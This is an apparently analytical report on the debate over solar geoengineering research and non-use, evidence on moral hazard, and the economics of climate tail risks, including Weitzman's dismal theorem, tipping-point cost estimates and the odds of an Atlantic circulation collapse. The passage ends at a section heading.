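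African governments have given the non-use proposal its most important political support. African environment ministers have called for a global non-use agreement, according to SRM360's *Facts and Myths*. In December 2025, the African group of countries began talks with other governments about such an agreement on the sidelines of the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (Geoengineering News, 2025) reports that the group wants to end funding, experiments, patents and official promotion. The assembly was not considering a resolution on the subject.

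Not all Africans who work on the subject agree. When a Guardian editorial backed the African governments' caution that month, Portia Adade Williams and Angela Churie Kallhauge replied that ending research would misrepresent African views and silence African scientists. In surveys summarised by SRM360, people in the global South are slightly more open to solar geoengineering than people in the North. They are also more worried about unequal power and weaker emissions cuts, which are two of the main reasons for the non-use agreement. Most people everywhere know little about the subject, so these opinions could easily change.

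### What supporters of research answer

Supporters reply that a government facing deadly heat or failed harvests might try solar geoengineering whether or not anyone had studied it. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* warns that a country acting in its own interest could cause large changes in other regions' climates. SRM360 lists releasing particles in only one hemisphere among the dangerous methods. Research could give a desperate government reason to avoid this method, and help its neighbours show that its geoengineering was harming them.

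This is a good argument for studying side effects and ways to detect a secret release. It is a weaker argument for designing aircraft or better particles, because that work also makes it easier for the desperate government to go ahead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, backed structured research in March 2026. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026), it argued that ignoring the subject could leave governments unprepared for later decisions.

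Research may also show that a method does not work. Bodansky and Parker's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of adding iron to the ocean to grow plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Critics feared that field tests would lead to large-scale use, but more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on the method, and policymakers lost interest. But governments also restricted ocean fertilisation by treaty, as Biermann and colleagues point out, so research may not deserve all the credit.

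Recent simulations at Washington University found that impurities from manufacturing could make diamond dust, which some scientists had hoped would reflect sunlight very well, up to 25% less effective, according to Geoengineering News. This result counts against diamond dust but not against solar geoengineering in general.

Researchers can also make the technique look better than it is by their choice of emissions scenarios. In *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, an update for campaigners against the technology, Chalmin (2026) examined 54 papers funded by the Degrees Initiative, a British charity that supports researchers in developing countries. Half of those that modelled deployment used only the hottest scenarios, such as RCP8.5, and none used a low-emissions one. Cooling prevents more harm in a hotter world, so the benefits look larger than they would on the world's current emissions path.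 Funders could fix this fairly cheaply by also asking for a middle scenario.

### Experiments on moral hazard

The objection that solar geoengineering research weakens mitigation matters so much because mitigation receives far more money than the research does. If the research reduced the $1,907 billion a year of mitigation finance by only 0.01%, the loss would be about $190 million a year, more than four times the research funding.

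*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, 2016) reports the first experiment to test moral hazard with real money. Merk and two co-authors gave each participant in an online study in Germany €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid for a cut of 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group then read about the benefits and risks of stratospheric aerosol injection, and another read more about future climate change, to check whether a longer text alone made a difference.

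People who had read about aerosol injection bought an average of 4.59 offsets, compared with 4.00 for those who had read only the basic text and 4.22 for those who had read the longer climate text. These differences were not statistically significant. After Merk and her co-authors adjusted for other characteristics, such as education and a sense of moral duty, the aerosol group bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group, a statistically significant difference.

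The simple comparison is more reliable than the adjusted one. Participants answered the questions about moral duty and the value of offsets after reading the texts, so the texts may have influenced their answers. Adjusting for those answers can therefore distort the result. The final sample of 658 also excluded nearly half of the people who finished the study, mostly because they answered too quickly to have read carefully.

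Based on the published averages and margins of error, reading about aerosol injection could plausibly have done anything from cutting purchases by 3% to raising them by about a third, so a large moral hazard effect is unlikely among these participants. But a 3% fall in mitigation finance would be $57 billion a year, and no experiment of this size could detect a fall of 0.01%.

Merk and her co-authors think people bought more offsets because they saw aerosol injection as a threat and wanted to make it unnecessary. Their evidence is mixed. People who opposed laboratory research on the technique bought more offsets, but so did people who had no objection to it.

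Later studies used larger samples. Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and measured their behavior rather than their stated intentions. Balanced information had little effect on engagement, but extreme messages could raise or lower it. Another study, described in SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, compared negative, neutral and very positive accounts of solar geoengineering. Support for emissions cuts fell only among people who had read that it was a "great solution" and that little else would be needed.

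In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 US residents and published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Some participants read about aerosol injection, some about the need to cut emissions, some about both and some about neither. Average support for climate policies did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had read about aerosol injection were more likely to think climate change was a daunting problem and that emissions cuts were necessary to solve it.

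These studies test people one at a time, but countries respond to each other. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), players had to cooperate to avoid a shared loss, and could also use a risky technology that might protect them. Related work by Cherry and others explains why the technology could either weaken or strengthen cooperation. A player who expects someone else to use it may contribute less because the danger seems smaller, or may contribute more so that the technology isn't needed.

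In the newest of these games, which Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy published in 2026, solar geoengineering could increase cooperation, but players mitigated less as the technology became more effective, according to Geoengineering News. Most surveys describe the technology as risky and imperfect. If research made it safer and more effective, the public might become less willing to cut emissions than these surveys suggest.

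*Navigating Plan C* (SRM360, 2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people who learn about solar geoengineering generally don't become less supportive of emissions cuts. But it warned that individual attitudes are weak evidence of what companies or governments would do.

### Governments and fossil fuel companies

Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of geoengineering, made this criticism of Antoan and colleagues in an online discussion of their paper. They had concluded that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, provided the public hears realistic messages. Corry replied that elites would probably decide how to use solar geoengineering, and that polls already show that most Americans want faster climate action than they get. Douglas MacMartin, who researches solar geoengineering, agreed that opinion surveys are a poor guide to policy. But he doubts that people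 would treat the technique as a reason to stop cutting emissions, just as they don't treat airbags as a reason to drive through red lights.

Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiment with Merk, has the same reservation. He told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. An oil company can gain a great deal if a few ministers delay a carbon tax by five years, even if it hasn't persuaded most voters.

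A government could also cut back on mitigation without lobbying. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide will do $100 of harm without solar geoengineering, but only $50 if a future programme works. A government that correctly gives the programme a 30% chance of working would value avoiding a tonne at $85. A government that mistakenly puts the chance at 80% would value avoiding a tonne at $60, and might set its carbon tax $25 too low.

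*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) examines this effect in an economic model. When everyone knows that solar geoengineering will start at a certain carbon concentration and continue reliably, carbon taxes fall and so does research into clean energy and carbon removal. This undermines a popular argument that solar geoengineering would "buy time" to develop these technologies, because lower carbon taxes reduce the reward for inventing them. But if the programme might stop suddenly, each extra tonne of carbon whose warming it hides becomes more dangerous, and can do more harm than in a world without solar geoengineering.

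The model is about the expected use of solar geoengineering, so research matters in it only if the results change what people expect. Good results would tend to lower the carbon tax, but finding that the technique fails, or that stopping it would be disastrous, would tend to raise the tax. Secrecy and exaggeration are therefore greater dangers than research itself.

Experience with adaptation and carbon removal offers only limited guidance. In the 1990s some people feared that talking about adaptation would weaken emissions cuts, and others later feared the same of carbon removal. According to SRM360, opponents of strict emissions cuts have promoted both as alternatives. Nobody can tell how much this slowed mitigation, because there is no world without adaptation or carbon removal to compare with this one. Informal surveys of experts, including SRM360's November 2025 *Emissions survey* of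 29 experts, have produced a range of views on how much solar geoengineering would delay or speed up progress on emissions.

Mike MacCracken, a veteran climate scientist, argued in the discussion with Corry that cheap wind and solar power now make a return to coal unlikely. Corry answered that companies will defend their large investments in oil and gas, even where renewables are cheaper. He is right that existing plants will not close quickly because of low renewable prices alone. Still, cheap renewables should make mitigation less dependent on political will than it was when the moral hazard debate began.

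SRM360 found no evidence that fossil fuel interests fund solar geoengineering. However, it could not identify the source of about $1 million, less than 1% of the total it examined, and accepts that it may have missed some funding. Chalmin points out that Quadrature Climate Foundation, one of the largest donors, gets its money from a hedge fund with $170 million invested in fossil fuel firms. This is a financial link to the industry, but a fund that holds shares in many industries differs from an oil company trying to delay climate policy.

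The lack of oil money is reassuring about who controls the research, but much less so about moral hazard, because a company can argue for delay by citing research that others funded. So far, SRM360 sees no clear sign that governments have used solar geoengineering to justify weakening their emissions cuts.

Moral hazard is also a much weaker objection to other research on climate tail risks. Neither measurements of the Atlantic circulation nor better estimates of climate sensitivity can substitute for cutting emissions. Good news from either could make governments relax, but they would be responding to a smaller danger. Opponents of solar geoengineering can therefore consistently support much more spending on research into extreme warming and tipping points.

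### Bans and outdoor tests

No treaty bans solar geoengineering outright. According to SRM360, the Environmental Modification Convention prohibits only hostile uses, while the Convention on Biological Diversity invites governments to consider restrictions. Countries also have a general duty to limit environmental harm to each other, which could be grounds for a legal challenge. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports some legal researchers' stricter reading of the law, in which the precautionary principle weighs against using the technology at all.

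The university published this in November 2026, two days after the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision. Opponents of research can cite that failure as further evidence that countries could not agree on how to control solar geoengineering, though supporters can cite it as a sign that the world may need a fallback.

Some national and state governments have moved to ban solar geoengineering on their own. Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons there in 2022 without permission. Tennessee and Florida have passed bans, but in March 2026 Arizona's governor vetoed one, calling it a response to a "non-existent problem". Much of the support for the American bans comes from the false belief that aircraft are already spraying chemicals to control the weather, so the bans are poor evidence of support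 for the non-use agreement.

Public opposition has stopped some of the best-known tests. Harvard researchers planned to release chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon, but cancelled the plan in 2024 after Indigenous and environmental groups resisted a test flight in Sweden, according to Poulin's *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback*. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, halted an experiment that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. The council had learned of the project from a newspaper. In Australia, researchers were still testing ways to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef in late 2025.

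British researchers are being more cautious. ARIA has given a Cambridge team £5.5 million to study possible particles, partly by sending them into the stratosphere on balloons and aircraft, Chalmin reports. The team will not release any of the particles during these flights. Sanborn and Sapinski rightly object that such a test cannot show how the climate would respond to full deployment. The flights can still test whether a particle stays reflective at high altitude.

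Make Sunsets has been much less careful. It sells "cooling credits" to pay for its balloons and was still launching them in February 2026, according to Poulin. In 2025 it told US regulators that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, which is far too little to affect the climate. SRM360 estimates that cooling the planet by 1°C would take hundreds of jets, each flying hundreds of times a year. Even so, many solar geoengineering researchers oppose the company because they think it discredits their work.

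### Stardust and the private market

Stardust Solutions is a more serious concern for both sides, because it has $75 million and a team of experienced scientists. It hopes to sell its technology to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Chalmin reports that the company planned to start releasing its particles in 2026 from aircraft about 18 kilometres up, but Poulin found it unclear whether any outdoor tests had taken place or would take place.

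Opponents see Stardust as the commercial interest they have long predicted. Its investors will make money only if governments buy the technology, and it has applied for a patent on its particles. Supporters have a different reason to worry, because they defend research partly on the grounds that it might show the technique fails, and a company in Stardust's position has little reason to look for that result or publish it. Stardust has also been criticized for its secrecy. In February 2026 it had not revealed what its particles were made of, but by September it had disclosed that they would use a food additive and the mineral that hardens eggshells, Kalaycı (2026) reports in *Şirket, Dünyayı Soğutma Planını Açıkladı*.

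A non-use agreement might not stop a company like this. Stardust is registered in the United States and based in Israel, and neither country would be bound unless it signed. The agreement would end public funding for development in the countries that did sign, including funding for projects like ARIA's that publish their plans, so it could leave more of the field to private firms. But every government that promised never to deploy the technology would be one fewer customer for Stardust, which would make the company less attractive to investors.

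Governments may also want the technology for strategic reasons. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering to gain an advantage over rivals, while regulation lags behind. In March 2026, the American Council for Capital Formation, a business-oriented policy group, urged the United States to lead the research before China does. Some of the field's discussions are also closed to the public. Researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland in November 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

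Opponents and supporters of the research could agree on some rules even if they disagree about budgets. Public funders could require grant recipients to publish failed results and give up patents, and could fund studies of side effects before delivery systems. Governments could also require companies to announce outdoor releases in advance. These rules would not satisfy people who think any research makes deployment more likely, but they would reduce the risk of a government buying the technology based on its seller's claims.

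## How much of the expected harm lies in extreme outcomes

A disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance can account for a small part of the expected harm from climate change or for most of it. Suppose warming has a 90% chance of costing the world 3% of its consumption, a 9% chance of costing 15% and a 1% chance of costing 80%. Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives an expected loss of 4.85% of consumption. The worst case contributes 0.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the total.

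This sum gives a dollar the same value in all three futures. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people who have less, and they measure how much more with a number called relative risk aversion. At a value of 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, and at a value of 3, eight times as much. Pindyck (2010) writes in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that economists mostly use values between 1.5 and 4.

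| Loss of consumption | Chance | Share of expected loss in money | Share of expected welfare loss, risk aversion of 2 | Share of expected welfare loss, risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 56% | 33% | 17% |
| 15% | 9% | 28% | 19% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 16% | 48% | 72% |

The worst case's share also depends heavily on its probability and on how much consumption it destroys. If its probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, it makes up 8% of the expected welfare loss with risk aversion of 2, and 21% with risk aversion of 3. If its probability stays at 1% but it destroys 95% of consumption, its share rises to 81% with risk aversion of 2, and 98% with risk aversion of 3. Nobody can measure either input well, so careful economists can disagree widely about how much the tail matters.

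### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that under certain assumptions the worst outcomes account for almost all of the expected harm, a result he called the dismal theorem.

In this argument, the fat tails come from limited data. If future consumption growth follows a bell curve and economists know its exact width, they can treat extreme disasters as vanishingly unlikely, because a bell curve has thin tails. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width could be greater than their estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve that is almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a bell curve's, because the record contains few extreme events.

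In the standard formula, the value of an extra dollar, which economists call marginal utility, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman then multiplies the chance of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in it. Suppose risk aversion is 2, and consumption has a 1% chance of falling by 90%, a 0.1% chance of falling by 99% and a 0.01% chance of falling by 99.9%. An extra dollar in those futures would be worth 100, 10,000 and 1 million times as much as it is today. Multiplying these values by their chances gives 1, 10 and 100. If this pattern continues, each more extreme outcome adds more than the one before, and the total grows without limit. If the chance instead fell a thousandfold at each step, the results would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would be finite.

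In Weitzman's model, the chances far out in the tail fall even more slowly than in the first case. In symbols, let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption, *f(y)* its probability curve and η risk aversion. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then proportional to

**∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy**

As consumption approaches zero, *y* goes to minus infinity. The first term grows exponentially while *f(y)* shrinks only as a power of *y*, so the integral is infinite for any positive level of risk aversion. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption in the future.

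### What the theorem implies for a budget

Weitzman did not think the world should spend all its income on the climate. To get a finite answer, he set a lower limit on consumption and linked it to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of losing civilisation. The answer then depends on that amount, which nobody knows.

In his own example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends human life, and risk aversion is 2. If people value civilisation at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, they would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the danger, before any discounting of the future. If they value it at 100 times, which is roughly what studies find for a single human life, they would give up 33%. Both figures are enormous, but a government could not use them to set a budget.

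The theorem also contains no policies, as *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) points out, so it doesn't show what spending would achieve. An asteroid too large to deflect could account for nearly all the expected harm in the world and still justify no spending on deflection. A climate budget depends on how far each programme would reduce the chance or severity of disaster. Emissions cuts also make extreme outcomes less likely, and they compete for the same money.

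Weitzman thought economists and scientists already knew the middle of the range of outcomes fairly well, and that even slightly better knowledge of the bad tail would be worth more than further work on central estimates. He also wanted well-funded studies of geoengineering, including its side effects, in case runaway warming called for an emergency response. These recommendations make sense even if the expected loss is finite, as long as the tail contains a good deal of the harm and research can reveal something about it.

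### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus mainly objects to giving a dollar unlimited value. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, and the world could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

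He also suggests a way to tell whether tails matter for a given decision. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake it expects in a century. Planners could repeat the calculation for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, then for one in ten thousand years. If the safe distance levels off, the tail matters only up to a point. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. The dismal theorem describes the second situation, and Nordhaus doubts that climate change is an example of it.

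As part of his evidence, he examined changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of cases, mostly because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. More severe declines were rarer, and their frequency fell quickly enough with severity that, by his calculation, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 to produce an infinite expectation.

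That margin is smaller than it looks. When Nordhaus used only the most severe declines, his estimates implied a threshold of about 3.3 to 3.4, which is within Pindyck's range. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can import food, receive aid and send its people abroad, and none of that would be possible if the whole world were ruined.

Nordhaus also thinks physical evidence shows a limit to how hot the planet could get. Antarctic ice cores record 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and imply about 11°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. That figure overstates the effect of carbon dioxide, because warming also releases carbon dioxide from natural stores, so he treats about 12°C as a safe upper limit for climate sensitivity. Weitzman had assumed a 5% chance of at least 10°C from a doubling and a 1% chance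 of at least 20°C, once natural carbon releases were included. Nordhaus found these figures statistically flawed because Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, when pooling partly independent studies should give a narrower range than most of them give alone.

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) calls tail events important but finds no universal rule for when analysts should weigh costs against benefits.

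Pindyck shows that a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. He compares two probability curves for warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is about 4% under the fat-tailed curve and less than 1% under the thin-tailed one. He assumes that an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable above some temperature, because the damage is already catastrophic. If that temperature is anything up to nearly 10°C, preventing warming is worth more under the thin-tailed curve.

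This happens because the thin-tailed curve puts more probability on moderate warming, with a 26% chance of between 2°C and 4.5°C, compared with 13% for the fat-tailed curve. If 20°C of warming counts as no worse than 10°C, the fat-tailed curve's extra chance of reaching 20°C can matter less than the thin-tailed curve's extra chance of reaching 4°C. The result partly reflects his damage formula, under which even 3°C of warming destroys three-quarters of consumption. But even with milder formulas, economists cannot determine how much to spend from the shape of the tail unless they also know how damage rises with temperature.

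He adds that climate change is one of many possible catastrophes, along with nuclear terrorism and an uncontrollable virus. If there were 12 such dangers and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120% of GDP, so they would have to pay less for each. Other disasters could also leave the world poorer and make a further climate loss more painful, which would slightly raise what people would pay to avoid it, but the budget limit outweighs this effect unless the dangers are few.

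### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the infinity a "side show". Any cap on the value of a dollar makes it a large finite number, but its size then depends on the cap. In his example, an American life is worth about $10 million, or some 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 ppm of carbon dioxide, his fat-tailed curve would give about a one-in-20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. Assuming that much warming would kill all of humanity, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. Weitzman admits that the calculation has serious flaws and offers it to show how hard it is to choose a cap.

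He makes a similar point about damage. A well-known economic model of the time implied that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. If the economy grew 2% a year for two centuries, output would then be 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, which would not be a catastrophe. But a study he cites found that at 11°C to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat could kill a person within about six hours. The model's designer never intended its formula for such temperatures. An analyst who uses it there anyway is assuming that extreme warming would do little harm, however likely it is.

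Weitzman agrees that other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, might each deserve their own rough estimate. In 2009 he judged climate change especially worrying because people know much less about it than about asteroid orbits. He argues that facing many dangers does not make any one of them smaller, so it is no reason to leave extreme climate outcomes out of the calculation.

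That answers the charge that he exaggerates the danger but doesn't solve Pindyck's budget problem. A government that accepted every item on the list would still have to choose among them, so it would need to know what a given sum could achieve against each.

Weitzman also argues that wrongly assuming a thin tail would do more harm than wrongly assuming a fat one. A policymaker who considers the two models equally likely should therefore lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance would not decide by tossing a coin. This argument is persuasive when the insurance is cheap and safe. It is weaker, as Weitzman recognises, when the remedy has a fat tail of its own.

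Nordhaus and Pindyck are therefore more convincing than Weitzman on whether the expected loss is infinite, but his argument against assigning the tail a precise share is still the stronger one. Both conclusions can hold in the three-outcome example, where every share is finite but modest changes to the worst outcome move its share from 8% to 98%.

### Estimates for tipping points

Economists have tried to replace invented numbers with estimates for particular dangers. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 52 papers on the economics of tipping points. Many represented tipping points crudely, for example as an arbitrary cut in world output. The review combined models from the studies with a physical basis, covering eight tipping points, into a single model of the climate and the economy, and ran it 10,000 times with different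 values for the uncertain quantities.

Together, the eight tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon (the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide) from $52 to $65, an increase of 24.5%. Tipping points therefore account for about a fifth of the new total.

| Tipping point | Change in the expected social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane released from the seabed | +13.1% |
| Carbon released from thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
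| Breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Breakup of the Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| A more variable Indian monsoon | +1.3% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | −1.7% |

The increase is larger under some other assumptions. With risk aversion of 2, higher than in the main estimate, it rises to 58.2%. The median increase is then only 22%, so a few very bad runs account for most of the difference, as the 80% loss does in the three-outcome example. If warming reduces economic growth year after year instead of lowering output once, tipping points add 87%. The average increase across all the assumptions Dietz and colleagues tested is 42.8%, with a roughly one-in-ten chance of a doubling, which is the figure "Climate Endgame" cites.

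These figures do not directly measure the share of harm in extreme outcomes. Some of the carbon from permafrost will escape gradually even with moderate warming, so these emissions are not limited to extreme outcomes. The social cost of carbon measures the harm from emitting one more tonne, not the total harm, so a tipping point the world had already passed could be extremely damaging and still add little to it.

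Critics think the estimates are far too low. Keen and colleagues argued in a letter that the conclusions and methods made no sense. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) agreed that their numbers were "probable underestimates", because the literature left out some tipping points, interactions between them and kinds of damage. But they objected that the critics seemed to take larger damages for granted when the evidence was highly uncertain.

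Two rows in the table support the critics. The Amazon figure counts only the carbon that dying trees would release, equal to about five years of fossil fuel emissions, because no study had yet put a price on the other losses. The Atlantic figure is negative because a weaker current would offset some of the warming in Europe. It covers only a slowdown, by two-thirds in the most severe version tested, and not an outright collapse, which could do damage far beyond Europe.

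The seabed methane figure, however, could be too high or too low. It ranged from 4% to 49% depending on how much gas the underlying studies assumed would escape. Seabed methane release accounts for more than half of the total increase and is one of the least certain processes in the model.

### How likely very high warming looks now

The evidence on climate sensitivity has improved since Weitzman and his critics wrote. In 2011 he assumed a 15% chance that sensitivity was at least 4.5°C and compared a thin-tailed curve with a fat-tailed one. The IPCC's current range implies about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, compared with about 11% under his fat-tailed curve. The last column below keeps the shape of his fat-tailed curve but refits it to the IPCC's figure.

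| Climate sensitivity of at least | Thin tail (2011) | Fat tail (2011) | Fat tail refitted to the IPCC's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The refitted chance of 10°C is about a sixth of Weitzman's figure, but still thousands of times higher than his thin-tailed estimate. No measurement supports either number, because 10°C is far beyond any warming people have experienced. The chance of 6°C is better supported, and it has fallen to about 2% even on the fat-tailed curve.

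Recent research is less reassuring about warming of 4°C or 5°C, because natural carbon releases would amplify the effect of high climate sensitivity. The risk also grows after 2100. Hausfather estimates that under current policies, the chance of 4°C rises from about 3% by 2100 to 25% by 2150.

A disaster with a chance of several percent can account for much of the expected harm even without risk aversion. If the 80% loss in the three-outcome example had a 5% chance, with the mild outcome correspondingly less likely, that loss would make up half of the expected monetary loss and, with risk aversion of 2, more than four-fifths of the welfare loss. However, most economic estimates put the damage from 4°C of warming far below 80% of consumption, so a 25% chance of 4°C does not imply a 25% chance of a loss that large. The temperature evidence is also a weak guide to how often such warming would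 lead to social collapse.

### The odds of an Atlantic collapse

Scientists have no agreed probability for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. "Medium confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and can't be converted into odds.

Two studies from 2025 illustrate the disagreement since then. Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models with extreme increases in greenhouse gases or in fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept some of it going in every case. Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued beyond 2100. Under the highest emissions scenario, the circulation eventually became extremely weak and shallow in every model they examined, and this sometimes happened under intermediate and low emissions too.

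These findings conflict less than they appear to. A current can keep moving a little water but carry so little heat to northern Europe that people there would call it a collapse. The longer simulations also gave the feedbacks more time to take effect. However, their most alarming results come from a scenario that modellers have since retired as implausible. The share of models that show a shutdown is also not the probability of one, because the models may share errors and most leave out meltwater from Greenland, which would make a shutdown more likely.

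A severe weakening after 2100 is therefore plausible, while an abrupt collapse in the next few decades is harder to judge. The expected harm depends heavily on how likely a collapse is. If a collapse would eventually reduce world consumption by 10%, a 1% chance of it would add 0.1 percentage points to the expected loss. A 20% chance would add 2 points, more than twice what the 80% loss contributes in the three-outcome example. Both the 10% and the 20% are invented, and economists know even less about the size of the loss than oceanographers know about the probability of a collapse.

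## Whether large climate budgets crowd out or bring in research on worst cases

If funders had spent less on other climate work, scientists might know more about the odds of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, or they might know even less. It depends on whether mainstream climate budgets crowd out research on worst cases, by reducing spending on it, or crowd it in, by increasing that spending. In the first case, funders could help by moving some of the money to worst-case research, but in the second, cutting mainstream budgets to pay for it could backfire.

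Whether mainstream climate budgets crowd out or bring in tail research depends on how much funding tail research would have received if those budgets had not grown. Suppose tail research grows from $20 million to $160 million a year while mainstream budgets double. If it would have reached $200 million with flat mainstream budgets, their growth crowded out $40 million. If it would have reached only $100 million, their growth brought in $60 million. The published totals would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which effect occurred.

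A better study would compare the number of grants for tail-risk research before and after an event that changed mainstream climate budgets for reasons unrelated to tail risks. No such study seems to exist for climate, so the remaining evidence comes from funding histories and from other fields.

### How mainstream spending could crowd out tail research

Crowding out is most likely where a budget is fixed. If an agency with $100 million for ocean science spends an extra $10 million on ordinary coastal flooding, it has $10 million less for everything else, including research on the Atlantic circulation. Specialists can be harder to find than money, because it takes years to train someone to model ocean currents. A large new programme on regional rainfall may therefore hire people who would otherwise have studied a collapse of the circulation.

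Most mainstream climate finance doesn't compete with worst-case research for money, because its investors want a return. Nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature, according to Abraham and colleagues. They want public funders to leave mature technologies to private investors and spend the money on neglected sectors such as industry, farming and waste. A government could also put some of that money into research.

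Political targets can also influence which questions scientists study. The Paris Agreement's limits may explain why recent IPCC reports mention 1.5°C so often. But modellers kept simulating very hot scenarios, so the limits probably affected the content of IPCC reports more than the choice of scenarios to model.

Scientists may also avoid alarming conclusions. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a mild one. They add that fear of attack from climate sceptics may make scientists more cautious. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing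 permafrost would release.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. The IPCC's first assessment predicted too much warming, and an underestimate can come from a model that represents ice sheets badly rather than from scientists' caution. Brysse and colleagues noted in 2013 that emissions were tracking the highest scenarios, but emissions have since been closer to the middle ones. A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, expressed doubt about the idea and called it ironic that papers criticizing scientific caution contained so many caveats.

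Even if the bias is real, large climate budgets may not be the cause. Cautious scientists would still be cautious in a small, poorly funded field, and solar geoengineering would still be taboo, largely because of worries about moral hazard. Mainstream funding would be crowding out research on worst cases only if it made these pressures stronger, for example because scientists with large grants have more to lose from a controversial project. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

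### How it could bring tail research in

Research on tail risks relies heavily on tools that mainstream budgets pay for. A team studying ice sheet collapse may spend $2 million a year and use satellites that cost hundreds of millions. In 2025 the UK's Natural Environment Research Council, a mainstream science funder, began a five-year, £10.5 million project on modelling solar geoengineering, according to SRM360, and that budget would not go far without existing climate models.

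Mainstream budgets also pay to train researchers. The University of Chicago's Climate Systems Engineering initiative, which studies solar geoengineering, carbon removal and ways to stabilise glaciers, plans to have ten permanent faculty members. It expects $14.6 million over three years. That is far too little to train a generation of climate scientists, so it will presumably recruit many people who trained on ordinary climate questions.

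A crowded field may also lead some donors to fund neglected work. Founders Pledge's *$50M Anonymous Donation Powers Climate Solutions in a Pivotal Moment* describes this strategy. China produces nearly 30% of global emissions but gets less than 6% of known foundation funding for mitigation, so the charity's Climate Fund gave $3 million to start a programme at Tsinghua University on converting coal plants to cleaner heat. The same reasoning would apply well to research on tail risks, but the grants described are all for mitigation, and donors looking for neglected work can find plenty of it within the mainstream.

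### What set off the rise in solar geoengineering funding

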